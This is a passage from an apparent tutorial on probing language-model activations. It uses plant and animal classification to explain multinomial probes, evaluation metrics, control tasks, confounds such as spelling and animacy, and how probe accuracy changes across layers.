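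Differences between class means give a more stable direction than logistic weights do. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its data in half and compared the directions from the two halves. For English text in the model E2B, read at the last token, the agreement was 0.86 for differences between means and 0.52 for logistic weights, where 1 is perfect agreement. It seems sensible to use the logistic probe to measure how well the classes can be decoded, but to treat its exact direction with caution unless it stays much the same when the probe is refitted on different organisms.

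### The multinomial probe

For *K* taxonomic groups, the multinomial probe has a weight vector and a bias for each group. It computes a score for every group and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax, the function that language models apply to the scores of possible next tokens:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}} .$$

Take a dolphin and a probe with four groups.

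| Group | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 2.1 | 8.17 | 0.52 |
| Fish | 1.9 | 6.69 | 0.42 |
| Bird | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Reptile | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The probe classifies the dolphin correctly, but only narrowly. Training again minimises the cross-entropy, usually with an L2 penalty on all the weights. The dolphin adds −log 0.52, or about 0.65, to the loss, which is five times what the oak added in the logistic example, even though both were classified correctly.

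The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 3 to all four scores leaves them unchanged. A group's weight vector can therefore be interpreted only relative to the others. The boundary between mammals and fish, for example, depends on the difference between their weight vectors. With two classes, plant and animal, the multinomial probe becomes a logistic probe with *w* equal to the plant vector minus the animal vector.

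The probability of 0.42 for "fish" is the probe's output and depends on the training organisms and the penalty as well as on the activation, so it doesn't mean that the language model is 42 per cent confident that dolphins are fish. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) defines linear probing in terms of the model's own answers. Under this definition, a softmax probe applied to the model's final activation for a text has to reproduce the probabilities that the model would give to each possible answer if a question followed the text. If a model answered that dolphins are fish, a perfect probe of this kind would also give "fish", while a probe trained on zoologists' labels should give "mammal". Most probing studies use external labels like the zoologists'.

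#### One-against-rest probes

Instead of one multinomial probe, a researcher can train a separate logistic probe to distinguish each group, such as mammals or fish, from everything else. The probabilities from these probes need not sum to one. If the dolphin's four scores came from such probes, the sigmoid would give 0.89 for mammal, 0.87 for fish, 0.38 for bird and 0.27 for reptile. The dolphin would be classified as both a mammal and a fish, and researchers usually choose the group with the higher score. For a mushroom, all four probabilities might be low, which is useful information that a softmax hides because its probabilities always sum to one.

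Separate probes can fail when one group's activations lie between those of two others. If reptiles lie between fish and birds, for example, a single flat boundary can separate the fish or the birds from the rest, but not the reptiles. A multinomial probe can identify all three groups because the reptile score only has to be the highest in the middle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which probed for points along a continuous quantity rather than for organisms, found one-against-rest probes less effective at separating a class from all the others and used a multinomial probe instead.

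#### From groups to plants and animals

A multinomial probe with both plant and animal groups can also classify organisms as plants or animals. The probability of "plant" is the sum of the probabilities of all the plant groups. Suppose a probe with six groups gives a sea anemone these probabilities:

| Plant groups | Probability | Animal groups | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowering plant | 0.36 | Invertebrate | 0.31 |
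| Conifer | 0.04 | Fish | 0.24 |
| | | Mammal | 0.03 |
| | | Bird | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.40 | Total | 0.60 |

Flowering plants are the most probable single group, but the total probability is higher for "animal", which is correct. Adding up the probabilities would not help for the dolphin, because all four groups in that probe are animals.

High accuracy from these sums is weaker evidence that the plant–animal distinction is linearly decodable than the same accuracy from a logistic probe. The boundary where the plant and animal totals are equal is generally curved, because each total adds several exponentials. The sums can therefore separate plants from animals even if no single direction in the activations does, so a researcher testing for linear decodability needs the logistic probe too.

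### Measuring the errors

Accuracy is the share of test organisms that the probe classifies correctly. A confusion matrix gives more detail, with a row for each true group and a column for each predicted group. Here is an invented example with 100 animals.

| True group | Mammal | Bird | Fish | Reptile | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal (30) | 27 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 90% |
| Bird (50) | 0 | 49 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
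| Fish (15) | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 87% |
| Reptile (5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 20% |

The accuracy is 90 per cent, but the probe recognises only one reptile in five. A macro-averaged score gives every group equal weight regardless of its size. Here it is 74 per cent, the average of the four percentages in the last column, and it is lower than the accuracy because of the poor result on reptiles.

The percentages in the rows measure recall, the share of a group's members that the probe labels correctly. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions for a group that are correct. For fish it is 13 out of 18, because the probe also labeled three mammals and two reptiles as fish. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and many probing papers report its average over the classes, the macro F1.

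Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, needed such a measure because their 36,308 online comments were spread unevenly across 28 emotion labels, with 12,823 examples of "neutral" and 39 of "grief". A probe that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 35 per cent but a macro F1 below 0.02.

The majority baseline is the accuracy from always guessing the largest class. In the animal example it is 50 per cent, because half the animals are birds. Baselines can vary greatly even within one dataset. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed models for signs of misconceptions. Its majority baseline was 80 per cent for predicting whether an answer was correct and 15.8 per cent for predicting which concept was involved. A probe with 80 per cent accuracy would therefore be no better than the baseline on the first task but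 far better on the second.

For two classes, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen plant scores higher than a randomly chosen animal. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues used AUROC because the share of grammatical sentences varied between their test sets. AUROC also doesn't depend on the bias. In the two-dimensional example, the accuracy is two out of three, but the AUROC is 1 because the oak's score of 2.0 is higher than both animals' scores. The direction therefore ranks the three organisms correctly, and only the position of the boundary is wrong.

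None of these measures reflects how serious an error is. Classifying a dolphin as a fish is a smaller mistake than classifying it as a conifer. One can penalize each error by the number of levels one must climb from the true group to reach a group that includes the predicted one. With the six groups above, the penalty is 1 for an error within a kingdom and 2 for an error between kingdoms. A probe with ten errors in 100, all within kingdoms, would have an average penalty of 0.10, while a probe whose ten errors all confused plants with animals would have 0.20. Counting fixed ranks is better than counting links in WordNet, whose uneven levels would tend to make errors about animals look worse.

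### Why training accuracy is uninformative

A linear probe can fit random labels on a short list of organisms. It fits them if its weights and bias satisfy one equation for each training organism, *w* · *h* + *b* = 1 if the organism is labeled a plant and −1 if it is labeled an animal. These equations have *d* + 1 unknowns, the *d* weights and the bias. If there are at most *d* + 1 organisms in general position, the equations have an exact solution for any choice of labels. Points are in general position when they have no special alignment, such as three on one line in two dimensions.

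With 400 training organisms and 4,096 numbers per activation, fitting a probe gives 400 equations in 4,097 unknowns (one weight per number, plus a bias). The probe can therefore classify every training organism correctly even if the labels are random.

Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 also covers longer lists. For *N* points in general position in *d* dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear probe with a bias can fit is

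$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

out of 2ᴺ possible labellings. In two dimensions, the probe can fit all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. For example, if an oak and a water lily are at opposite corners of a square and a wolf and a cod are at the other two, no straight line separates the plants from the animals.

The share of labellings that the probe can fit falls to one half at 2(*d* + 1) points, which is 8,194 organisms for 4,096 dimensions. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows that in high dimensions this drop is almost sudden, from nearly all random labellings well below the threshold to almost none well above it.

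Unequal classes make random labels even easier to fit. Candès and Sur calculated how many examples a linear probe can separate when the data are normally distributed and the labels are unrelated to the data. If nine in ten labels are the same, the limit is about four examples per dimension, instead of two for equal classes. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 16,000 organisms, more than most researchers would use.

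Real activations do not fully meet Cover's assumption of general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that this assumption usually fails when data are concentrated on a structure with few dimensions, and they derive lower thresholds for such data. For example, if the activations of all organisms lay exactly in a flat subspace of 100 dimensions, the threshold would be about 200 organisms instead of 8,194. In the extreme case, activations are identical. Before the first layer, the last tokens of "red oak" and "white oak" have the same vector, so no probe can give them different labels.

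Training accuracy is still a poor measure, because activations usually vary slightly in many directions, and a weakly penalised probe can use large weights on these small variations to fit the training labels. A stronger penalty lowers the score on random labels, but then the training accuracy partly reflects the choice of λ. Researchers measure how much a particular probe can memorise by training it on a control task, in which each word is given a random label.

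### How much a small test can show

Accuracy on unseen organisms is uncertain when the test is small. Suppose a probe gets 39 out of 40 organisms right, or 97.5 per cent. The most familiar formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range from 93 to 102 per cent, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{c^2}{2n} \pm c\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{c^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{c^2}{n}}, \qquad c = 1.96,$$

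where p̂ is the measured accuracy and *n* is the number of test organisms. For 39 out of 40, it runs from about 87 to 99.6 per cent. For 390 out of 400, the accuracy is the same but the interval narrows to between 95.5 and 98.6 per cent.

The lower limit of 87 per cent is far above the majority baseline if the test set is 55 per cent animals, so the probe clearly detects some difference between the animals and the plants. But the test is too small to show whether it recognises animals in general or only vertebrates. A probe that recognised only vertebrates would be 94 per cent accurate on the IUCN's animals and plants, and would score 39 or 40 on a random sample of 40 of them about three times in ten.

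In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) report a Wilson interval with every probe accuracy. They used 200 held-out rhyming couplets to test whether activations from the first line predict the rhyme word of the second. Even with 200 examples, an accuracy of 50 per cent has an interval from 43 to 57 per cent, so small differences between layers or models can easily be noise.

The formula also assumes that the test examples are independent, but related organisms are not. In a separate experiment on changing the models' rhymes, Ma and Rui had many results from each of a few pairs of prompts, and they calculated their intervals by resampling whole pairs. For organisms, one can resample whole families, which will usually widen the interval.

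### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can separate classes that no flat boundary can, such as the oak and water lily at opposite corners of the square. The usual choice is a small neural network. *Model Internal Sleuthing* uses one with 64 hidden units, each computing a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and replacing negative results with zero. The network then applies a softmax to weighted sums of these 64 values. For four taxonomic groups and 4,096 numbers per activation, it has about 262,000 weights, sixteen times as many as a multinomial probe.

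A nonlinear probe's additional weights make its result harder to interpret. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used only linear probes in its main experiments because a nonlinear probe might solve the task by itself. In its preliminary tests, nonlinear probes raised accuracy but did not change which model did better or how accuracy rose and fell across layers. A nonlinear probe also has no single direction to compare with the class means or, as Gao and colleagues point out, to add to an activation to change the model's output.

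*Model Internal Sleuthing* tests whether the nonlinear probe's flexibility helps by subtracting each probe's score on a control task from its score on the real task, then comparing the two results. If the nonlinear probe's result is lower, it has used its extra capacity mostly to memorise.

Other studies have found little or no gain from nonlinear probes. In *MedProb* (2026), which probed vision-language models on medical questions, switching from logistic regression to a small network changed the average accuracy from 81.4 to 81.6 per cent in one model and from 81.3 to 80.9 per cent in another. *MedProb* presents this as evidence that the relevant knowledge is largely linear. However, the macro F1 fell from 82.3 to 71.3 in the first model, so the small network did considerably worse on some classes.

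Whether a two-layer network outperforms a linear probe also depends on the amount of data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* compared the two on two datasets, with twelve combinations of model and condition for each. With 565 examples, the network had a lower macro F1 than the linear probe in eleven of twelve cases. With 15,384 examples from the other dataset, its macro F1 was higher in all twelve, by 0.007 to 0.032. A list of a few hundred organisms is closer in size to the smaller dataset. If the two kinds of probe tie on such a list, the categories may be encoded linearly, or the network may have had too few organisms to learn anything more complicated.

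## Other explanations of a high score and the controls that test them

A logistic probe that labels 97 per cent of its test organisms correctly may have found how the model encodes the difference between plants and animals. It may also have memorised names, or used spelling or some other property that most animals have and most plants lack. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the labels, the input to the classifier or the list of organisms, because the explanations predict different results.

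### Memorising the names

If a researcher puts 200 names into ten sentences each and splits the 2,000 activations at random, almost every name in the test set will also occur in the training set. The probe can then score well by learning separately that "oak" goes with "plant" and "fox" with "animal", even if the activations for "oak" and "fern" have nothing in common.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise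 its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Their activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

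The three probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the larger network learns nonsense tags nearly as well, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's values to zero during training, was then the usual way to restrain probes. It made little difference to the larger network, whose selectivity with dropout was 4.1 points. Shrinking the hidden layer and training on fewer sentences each worked better.

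Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe there gets part of its accuracy from recognising words.

The result of a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, which is a weakness because the task is meant to measure only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, showed this by comparing GPT-2 with a copy whose parameters they had reset to random values. On random tags, logistic regression scored 48.8 per cent with the trained model and 35.8 per cent with the random copy, and a small neural network scored 69.6 and 45.7 per cent.

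Low selectivity can therefore result from the model keeping its words very distinct rather than from a flaw in the probe. Comparing the selectivity of two probes on the same activations still seems reasonable, because the activations are held constant, but comparing selectivity between two models is riskier.

Researchers still use the measure, and Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines among their standards for probing studies. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used selectivity to follow 12 properties of text through the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative at every stage of training for two properties, both about a word's grammatical place in its sentence. The random labels depended only on the word, which a linear probe could easily identify, whereas the real labels depended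 on the sentence. Accuracy on the real labels still rose during training, so negative selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing.

### A control task for organism names

For plants and animals, the researcher would randomly label each name "plant" or "animal" and keep that label in all ten sentences containing the name. "Oak" might become an animal and "fox" a plant. Each label should be as common as it is in the real data. If the probe scores 98 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones, it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising the label for each name.

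Guessing between two equally common labels is right half the time, so selectivity can hardly exceed 50 percentage points. With six equally common groups, the limit is about 83 points. A logistic probe and a multinomial probe may therefore have very different selectivities just because they have different numbers of labels.

The control task stops being useful when each name appears only once, or when all the sentences about a name are in the same set. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on a control task has a ceiling. If a share *s* of the test examples have names that also occur in training, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, then

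$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1 - s)\,c .$$

When the researcher splits the sentences at random, *s* is close to 1 and the ceiling is close to 100 per cent. When no test name occurs in training, *s* is 0 and the ceiling is *c*, which is 55 per cent if 55 per cent of the labels are "animal". No probe can work out the random label of a name that was not in its training data, however much it can memorise. Selectivity is then accuracy minus the guessing rate, which the researcher already knew.

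Wang, Mallinar and colleagues ran into this when they probed for word frequency and similar statistics, using different words or word sequences for training and testing. They scored these probes with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The control probes scored below 0, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, used no control tasks, on the grounds that its task did not allow a probe to memorise a label for each word.

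With organisms, a probe can still memorise the labels of a test species' relatives, such as other oaks, after a random split of species. A better control task would give one random label to each *genus*, so that all oaks might become animals while all maples stay plants. The test oaks would then have relatives in the training set with the same random label. If the probe scores 90 per cent on this task, it can learn arbitrary labels genus by genus, and its score on the real labels might come from doing the same.

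Mehrafarin and Konstas built their controls on this principle. Their probes predicted success from activations in a model's written reasoning, and an obvious shortcut was to use only how far along the reasoning was. One control gave all activations at a given position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that a control probe could only learn how often each position led to success. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this second control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

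A genus-level control complements a test on held-out branches, where memorising genera does not help the probe. Good accuracy on many held-out families is stronger evidence than any selectivity score from a random split.

### A selectivity test on hypernyms

The closest published result to a selectivity test on taxonomy is about hypernyms in general. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) put each of 86 words into eight prompts, such as "X is a type of" and "What kind of thing is a X?". Nadaf then trained a neural network with 1,024 hidden units to predict the word's hypernym from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The network scored every token in the model's vocabulary, and a prediction counted as correct if the hypernym was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

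Nadaf put all eight prompts for a word in the same set, either training or test. For the control task, Nadaf gave each word a random hypernym from the same list and kept it the same in all eight prompts. The last column shows the results when Nadaf trained no probe and instead multiplied the activations by the model's own unembedding vectors.

| Model | Real hypernyms | Random hypernyms | Selectivity | Model's own unembedding |
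|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The probes passed in all six models. The control probes could not have memorised the labels of the test words, because those words were new. They scored about 0.2 by predicting hypernyms that are common in the data. The comparison therefore shows that the real probes learned more than which answers are frequent.

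In another of Nadaf's tasks, probes for the typical colour of an object scored between 0.82 and 0.88, but the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The control scores were this high because there are so few colours that ten guesses cover nearly all of them. A multinomial probe with six taxonomic groups would have the same problem if the researcher accepted any of its top few answers.

The hypernym result is weaker evidence about organisms than it appears in the table. The test set is a fifth of 86 words, or only about 17, and each figure comes from the best of 16 to 21 layers. The prompts are also explicit requests for the category. Nadaf describes the information as nonlinearly encoded, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the unembedding vectors are only one fixed linear readout. An ordinary linear probe might have done just as well, but Nadaf did not train one on the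 hypernyms.

### Spelling

A classifier that uses only the last five letters of a family's scientific name can sort families into plants and animals almost perfectly. Zoological naming rules require animal family names to end in "-idae", as in Felidae, the cats. Plant family names end in "-aceae", as in Rosaceae, the roses, apart from a few old names that botanists still allow.

Language models have learned this association too. The website Neuronpedia catalogues features found in language models with sparse autoencoders. An automatic labeller described one of these features, from layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B, as relating to biological taxonomy. The site lists the tokens whose next-token scores each feature raises or lowers most.

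| Tokens with higher scores | Change | Tokens with lower scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Plants" | +0.29 | "idae" | −0.16 |
| " plant" | +0.27 | " Animal" | −0.14 |
| "aceae" | +0.20 | | |
| "植物" (Chinese for "plant") | +0.19 | | |

The same direction promotes the word for plants in two languages and the ending of plant family names, and suppresses "Animal" and the ending of animal family names. These figures measure the feature's effect on the output, not which inputs activate it, so we can't conclude from them that the model recognises plants by their spelling.

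The list shows that "aceae" and "idae" are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary. Before the first layer, all family names that end in the "aceae" token therefore share one activation at their last token, and all that end in the "idae" token share another. A logistic probe would separate the two sets perfectly before the model had computed anything.

Species names don't have these endings, but they contain weaker clues. "Officinalis", which refers to use in medicine, occurs in the Latin names of sage, lemon balm and many other herbs, but also in that of the common cuttlefish, *Sepia officinalis*. Some English names end in "-wort", "-berry" or "-bird". Flexible probes may be especially likely to rely on such clues. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their neural network probe often tagged the word "Systems" in company names as a plural name because of its final "s", an error that the linear probe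 made much less often.

#### Baselines

To find out how much spelling contributes to the score, a researcher can train the same kind of classifier on other inputs, keeping the same split of organisms into training and test sets.

| Input to the classifier | What it contains | If it matches the probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams: counts of short letter sequences, such as "oak" or "eae" | Spelling only | The probe's score is no evidence that the model knows anything about organisms |
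| The model's input embeddings, the lookup vectors before the first layer | Token identity and whatever the model has stored about each token | The layers may add nothing that the probe needs |
| Static word vectors, such as word2vec or GloVe | Which words tend to occur near the name in text | The category is recoverable without a modern language model |
| Activations from the same model with random weights | Token identity, scrambled by untrained layers | Training the model made no difference to the probe |

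For names with several tokens or words, the second and third baselines are fairest when they average the vectors. The first baseline seems to be the most important for Latin names and to need the least compute. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, uses a similar baseline, a classifier given only the words of the prompt. It also trains a probe on shuffled labels, and that probe scored 48.75 per cent, close to chance. Shuffling the labels helps catch mistakes in the experiment, but it cannot show whether the probe relied on spelling, because it also breaks the link between label and spelling.

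Random-weight baselines differ a lot between studies. Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2's parameters. Logistic regression then classified named entities, such as people, organisations and dates, with 29.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.8 per cent for the trained model and 15.9 per cent for always guessing the largest class. Hewitt and Liang randomised only ELMo's layers and kept its trained input vectors, which already contain a good deal of information about each word. A linear probe on this model tagged words with 96.3 per cent accuracy, almost as high as the 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second layer. Comparing a trained model with this kind of baseline measures what the trained layers add, whereas a full reset measures what the probe can do with token identities alone.

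When a probe is tested on organisms it wasn't trained on, the representations from a fully random model can help it only if the test names share tokens with the training names. For example, "red oak" and "white oak" share "oak", and Rosaceae and Fagaceae may share "aceae". If a probe on a fully random model does much better than the majority baseline, the training and test names overlap too much.

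A probe that does better on a trained model than on a random one may still be detecting a property that merely correlates with the label. A trained model also encodes such properties, and a random copy mostly does not, so they would produce the same gap. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, predicted the genre of a text from activations in Mistral 7B, with macro F1 scores of up to 98 per cent on one dataset and 71 on another. Their probes did consistently better on the trained model than on a random copy. They infer from this gap that the probes rely on true representations and not on spurious correlations, which is a stronger conclusion than the comparison supports.

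A more direct test uses names with misleading spelling. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on only the test organisms that the n-gram classifier gets wrong, such as the cuttlefish. If the probe is still right about nearly all of them, spelling cannot be the main explanation.

Invented family names provide another test. No text describes the "Morvanaceae", so if the probe classifies them as plants, it must be because of the ending "-aceae". That could still reflect something the model has learned, since a botanist would draw the same conclusion, but it would be knowledge of naming rules, not of organisms.

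### Animacy

Most animals move, sense and act, and most plants don't do so in any obvious way. A probe trained on foxes and oaks might therefore detect animacy rather than the difference between animals and plants, and it would be just as accurate on wolves and beeches.

We have good reason to think language models encode something like animacy. Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, studied BERT and GPT-2, two older models with 12 layers each. Li collected about 50 common nouns each for animals, humans and objects, and averaged each noun's activations over up to 30 sentences. For each layer, Li subtracted the mean for objects from the mean for animals to get an animacy direction, then scored each word's animacy by its position along that direction.

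At every layer of BERT, animals scored highest, followed by humans and then objects. GPT-2 had the same order in its first 11 layers, though the difference between animals and humans was not statistically significant in layers 3 to 9. Li points out that people rank the words similarly. In one earlier survey, 1,500 English speakers rated 1,200 nouns. They rated animals, especially mammals and birds, higher than humans for being alive and likely to move, whereas grammars usually rank humans above animals.

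Part of this result follows from the method. The direction runs from the average object to the average animal, so animals must score higher than objects on average. The human category was not used to define the direction, but a third category will often fall between the two that were. The agreement with human ratings would be more convincing if it also held *within* a category, for example, if dogs scored higher than worms.

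Li's animacy direction was built without plants, but they might well fall between animals and objects on it too. If animals score high and plants score low, the direction can separate the two kingdoms, and a plant–animal probe may be detecting animacy instead of kingdom. A researcher can measure how well animacy separates them by training a logistic classifier on the animacy score alone. If that classifier labels 95 per cent of ordinary organisms correctly, a full probe's 97 per cent accuracy is little evidence that the model represents kingdoms.

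Unlike kingdom, animacy can change with the story. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, gave models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA short stories in which objects behave like people. In one, a girl sits next to a diamond that tells her it likes to eat erasers and sing songs. After this story, the models assigned a higher probability to the diamond being "foolish" than "valuable". Without the story, "valuable" was more probable. In large models, the adjective suited to an animate character was the more probable one in over 90 per cent of the 60 stories.

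The experiment measured the models' predictions, not their activations. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) later traced such behaviour to a set of internal components in four models. Together, the two studies suggest that models track animacy in context as well as associating it with particular words. This is useful for probing because the researcher can change an organism's animacy without changing its kingdom.

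### Frequency and edibility

A probe could also easily use word frequency. In the fully trained Pythia models, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues predicted a token's log frequency with a linear probe and reached an *R*² of 0.89 on held-out tokens. If a list contains famous mammals and obscure herbs, the probe can classify many of them correctly by separating common names from rare ones.

A classifier that receives only the log frequency of each name will show whether plant and animal names differ in frequency. If they do, the researcher can pair each animal with a plant whose name is about equally common. The second control of Mehrafarin and Konstas also adapts well to this problem. The researcher sorts the names into bands of similar frequency, shuffles the labels "plant" and "animal" within each band, and trains a control probe on the result. That probe can learn only that some bands contain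 more plants than others, so a probe trained on the true labels that does much better must have detected something besides frequency.

A probe could score well by detecting edibility, because many familiar plants are foods, such as wheat, carrots and apples, while many familiar animals, such as foxes and owls, are not. To test this, a researcher can deliberately strengthen the correlation by training a probe only on edible plants and inedible animals. The probe is then tested on inedible plants, such as yew and ivy, and edible animals, such as salmon and trout. If it had learned edibility, it would get most of these wrong. The result also gives an idea of how easily the probe learns a shortcut when one is available.

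### A test that separates animacy from kingdom

Matching works badly for animacy because few familiar animals are inanimate and few plants seem animate. The best approach is to train the probe on ordinary organisms and then test it on unusual ones and on some nonliving things.

| Test item | Expected result if the probe detects kingdom | Expected result if it detects animacy |
|---|---|---|
| Corals, sponges, barnacles | Animal | Plant |
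| Venus flytrap, sundew | Plant, like an oak | Closer to the animal side than an oak |
| Robots | No clear prediction | Animal |
| Rocks | No clear prediction | Plant, perhaps more strongly than an oak |

The corals and carnivorous plants are the most important test cases because they have correct answers. Robots and rocks belong to neither kingdom, so comparing the probe's scores for them is more useful than counting its classifications. If robots consistently score closer to animals than rocks do, animacy or movement probably contributes to the score. Cars and rivers move but do not sense or decide anything, so adding them would help to separate the effect of movement from that of animacy.

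Names such as "pitcher plant" and "flytrap" can help or mislead the probe. If the model answers that corals are plants, the probe's error on corals may reflect a mistake in the model.

There aren't many suitable organisms, so the results will be imprecise. If the probe labels 15 of 20 immobile animals correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 53 to 89 per cent. This would be enough to reject the idea that the probe relies entirely on animacy, because such a probe would label most of the 20 as plants. Animacy could still contribute substantially to the probe's score.

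A probe trained on examples such as foxes and oaks may classify nearly all sponges and barnacles as plants. Animacy and kingdom went together in its training data, so it could have learned either one. The errors show what this probe learned, but the activations may still encode kingdom separately. To find out, the researcher can add corals and sundews to the training set and test a new probe on sponges, barnacles and flytraps. If the new probe succeeds, the activations contained the information and the first probe used an easier cue.

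The stories in Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle can be adapted into a further test with ordinary plants. A researcher could write two passages of equal length, one in which an oak laughs and tells a girl a joke, and one in which it stands beside the girl and loses its leaves. Both passages would then continue "The girl looked at the oak", and the researcher would compare the activations at this last "oak". An oak in a fairy tale is still a tree, so a probe for kingdom should give similar scores in both passages, while the score from a probe for animacy should move towards "animal" in the first. If the score shifts a little but stays on the plant side, the probe is probably detecting a mixture of kingdom and animacy.

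## How accuracy changes from layer to layer

A layer curve shows probe accuracy at each layer of a model. To draw one for plants and animals, a researcher saves the activation for every organism's name at every layer and trains a separate logistic probe on each layer. All the probes use the same training and test organisms. Layer 0 is the lookup vector the model starts from, so a model with 32 layers gives a curve with 33 points.

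### What the shapes would mean

If accuracy is high at layer 0 and remains high in later layers, the stored vector for the word already encodes the category, and the later layers add little that improves the probe's accuracy. The model would still have learned the difference between an oak and a fox during training, but in much the same way as older static word vectors did.

Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer for several reasons. When a name has several tokens, such as *Quercus robur*, attention first has to bring information from the earlier tokens to the last one. The words before the name may also add clues about the organism. Or the layers may add knowledge that the model has stored about the word. Using single-token names after the same opening words isolates this last cause, because no earlier token can then distinguish an oak from a fox. Even then, the layers would only have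 put the category into a form that a linear probe can read, since the lookup vector already identifies the word.

Accuracy may also fall in the last layers, where the model turns to predicting the next token. After "The oak", the final activation must favour continuations such as "beside" or "was", and the oak's kingdom hardly matters for that. A fall means that the category has become harder to decode linearly, though the activations may still encode it in another form.

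Differences in activation scale between layers can also affect a probe's accuracy, regardless of what the layers encode. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found individual activation values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, while the largest in a Llama 3 model were around 30 to 40. If scale varies that much within one model, the same L2 penalty restricts the probe more at some layers than at others. Standardising the activations separately at each layer prevents this from distorting the comparison between layers.

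### What is known about organisms

No published study appears to have trained plant–animal or taxonomic-group probes at every layer and reported their accuracy. The evidence about how accuracy is likely to change across layers comes from studies of other properties of words, and research on how models represent organisms gives only hints.

Sakata and colleagues read organism names at one layer per model, between 38 and 63 per cent of the way through: layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 20 of 36 in Qwen3 8B and 25 of 40 in Qwen3 14B. They chose each layer, along with other settings, for the best average of decoding and editing success on development data, and used the same choice for organisms and four other hierarchies, so the best layer for decoding organisms alone could be different. *Latent Taxonomies* read layer 8 in both of its models, which have 12 and 16 layers,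 because earlier work had found high-level meaning in intermediate layers. It recovered the taxonomy there, but this result doesn't show how well other layers would have done.

In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) applied the Jacobian lens at every second layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters while the models listed as many animals as they could. The lens estimates from an intermediate activation how strongly the model tends towards producing a given word. The word "water" was more active while a model was naming water animals than while it was naming animals from unrelated groups, and this difference was largest in the middle layers. The activity of labels such as "water" also rose before the model switched to the corresponding group.

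Many of these groups are based on habitat or use, such as African animals or pets, and an alligator counts both as a water animal and as a member of the reptile and amphibian group. The lens also measures a tendency towards one particular word, and that tendency could be weak even where a probe would separate the groups perfectly. So the result makes the middle layers a reasonable place to look for animal categories, but it doesn't predict how accurate a probe would be.

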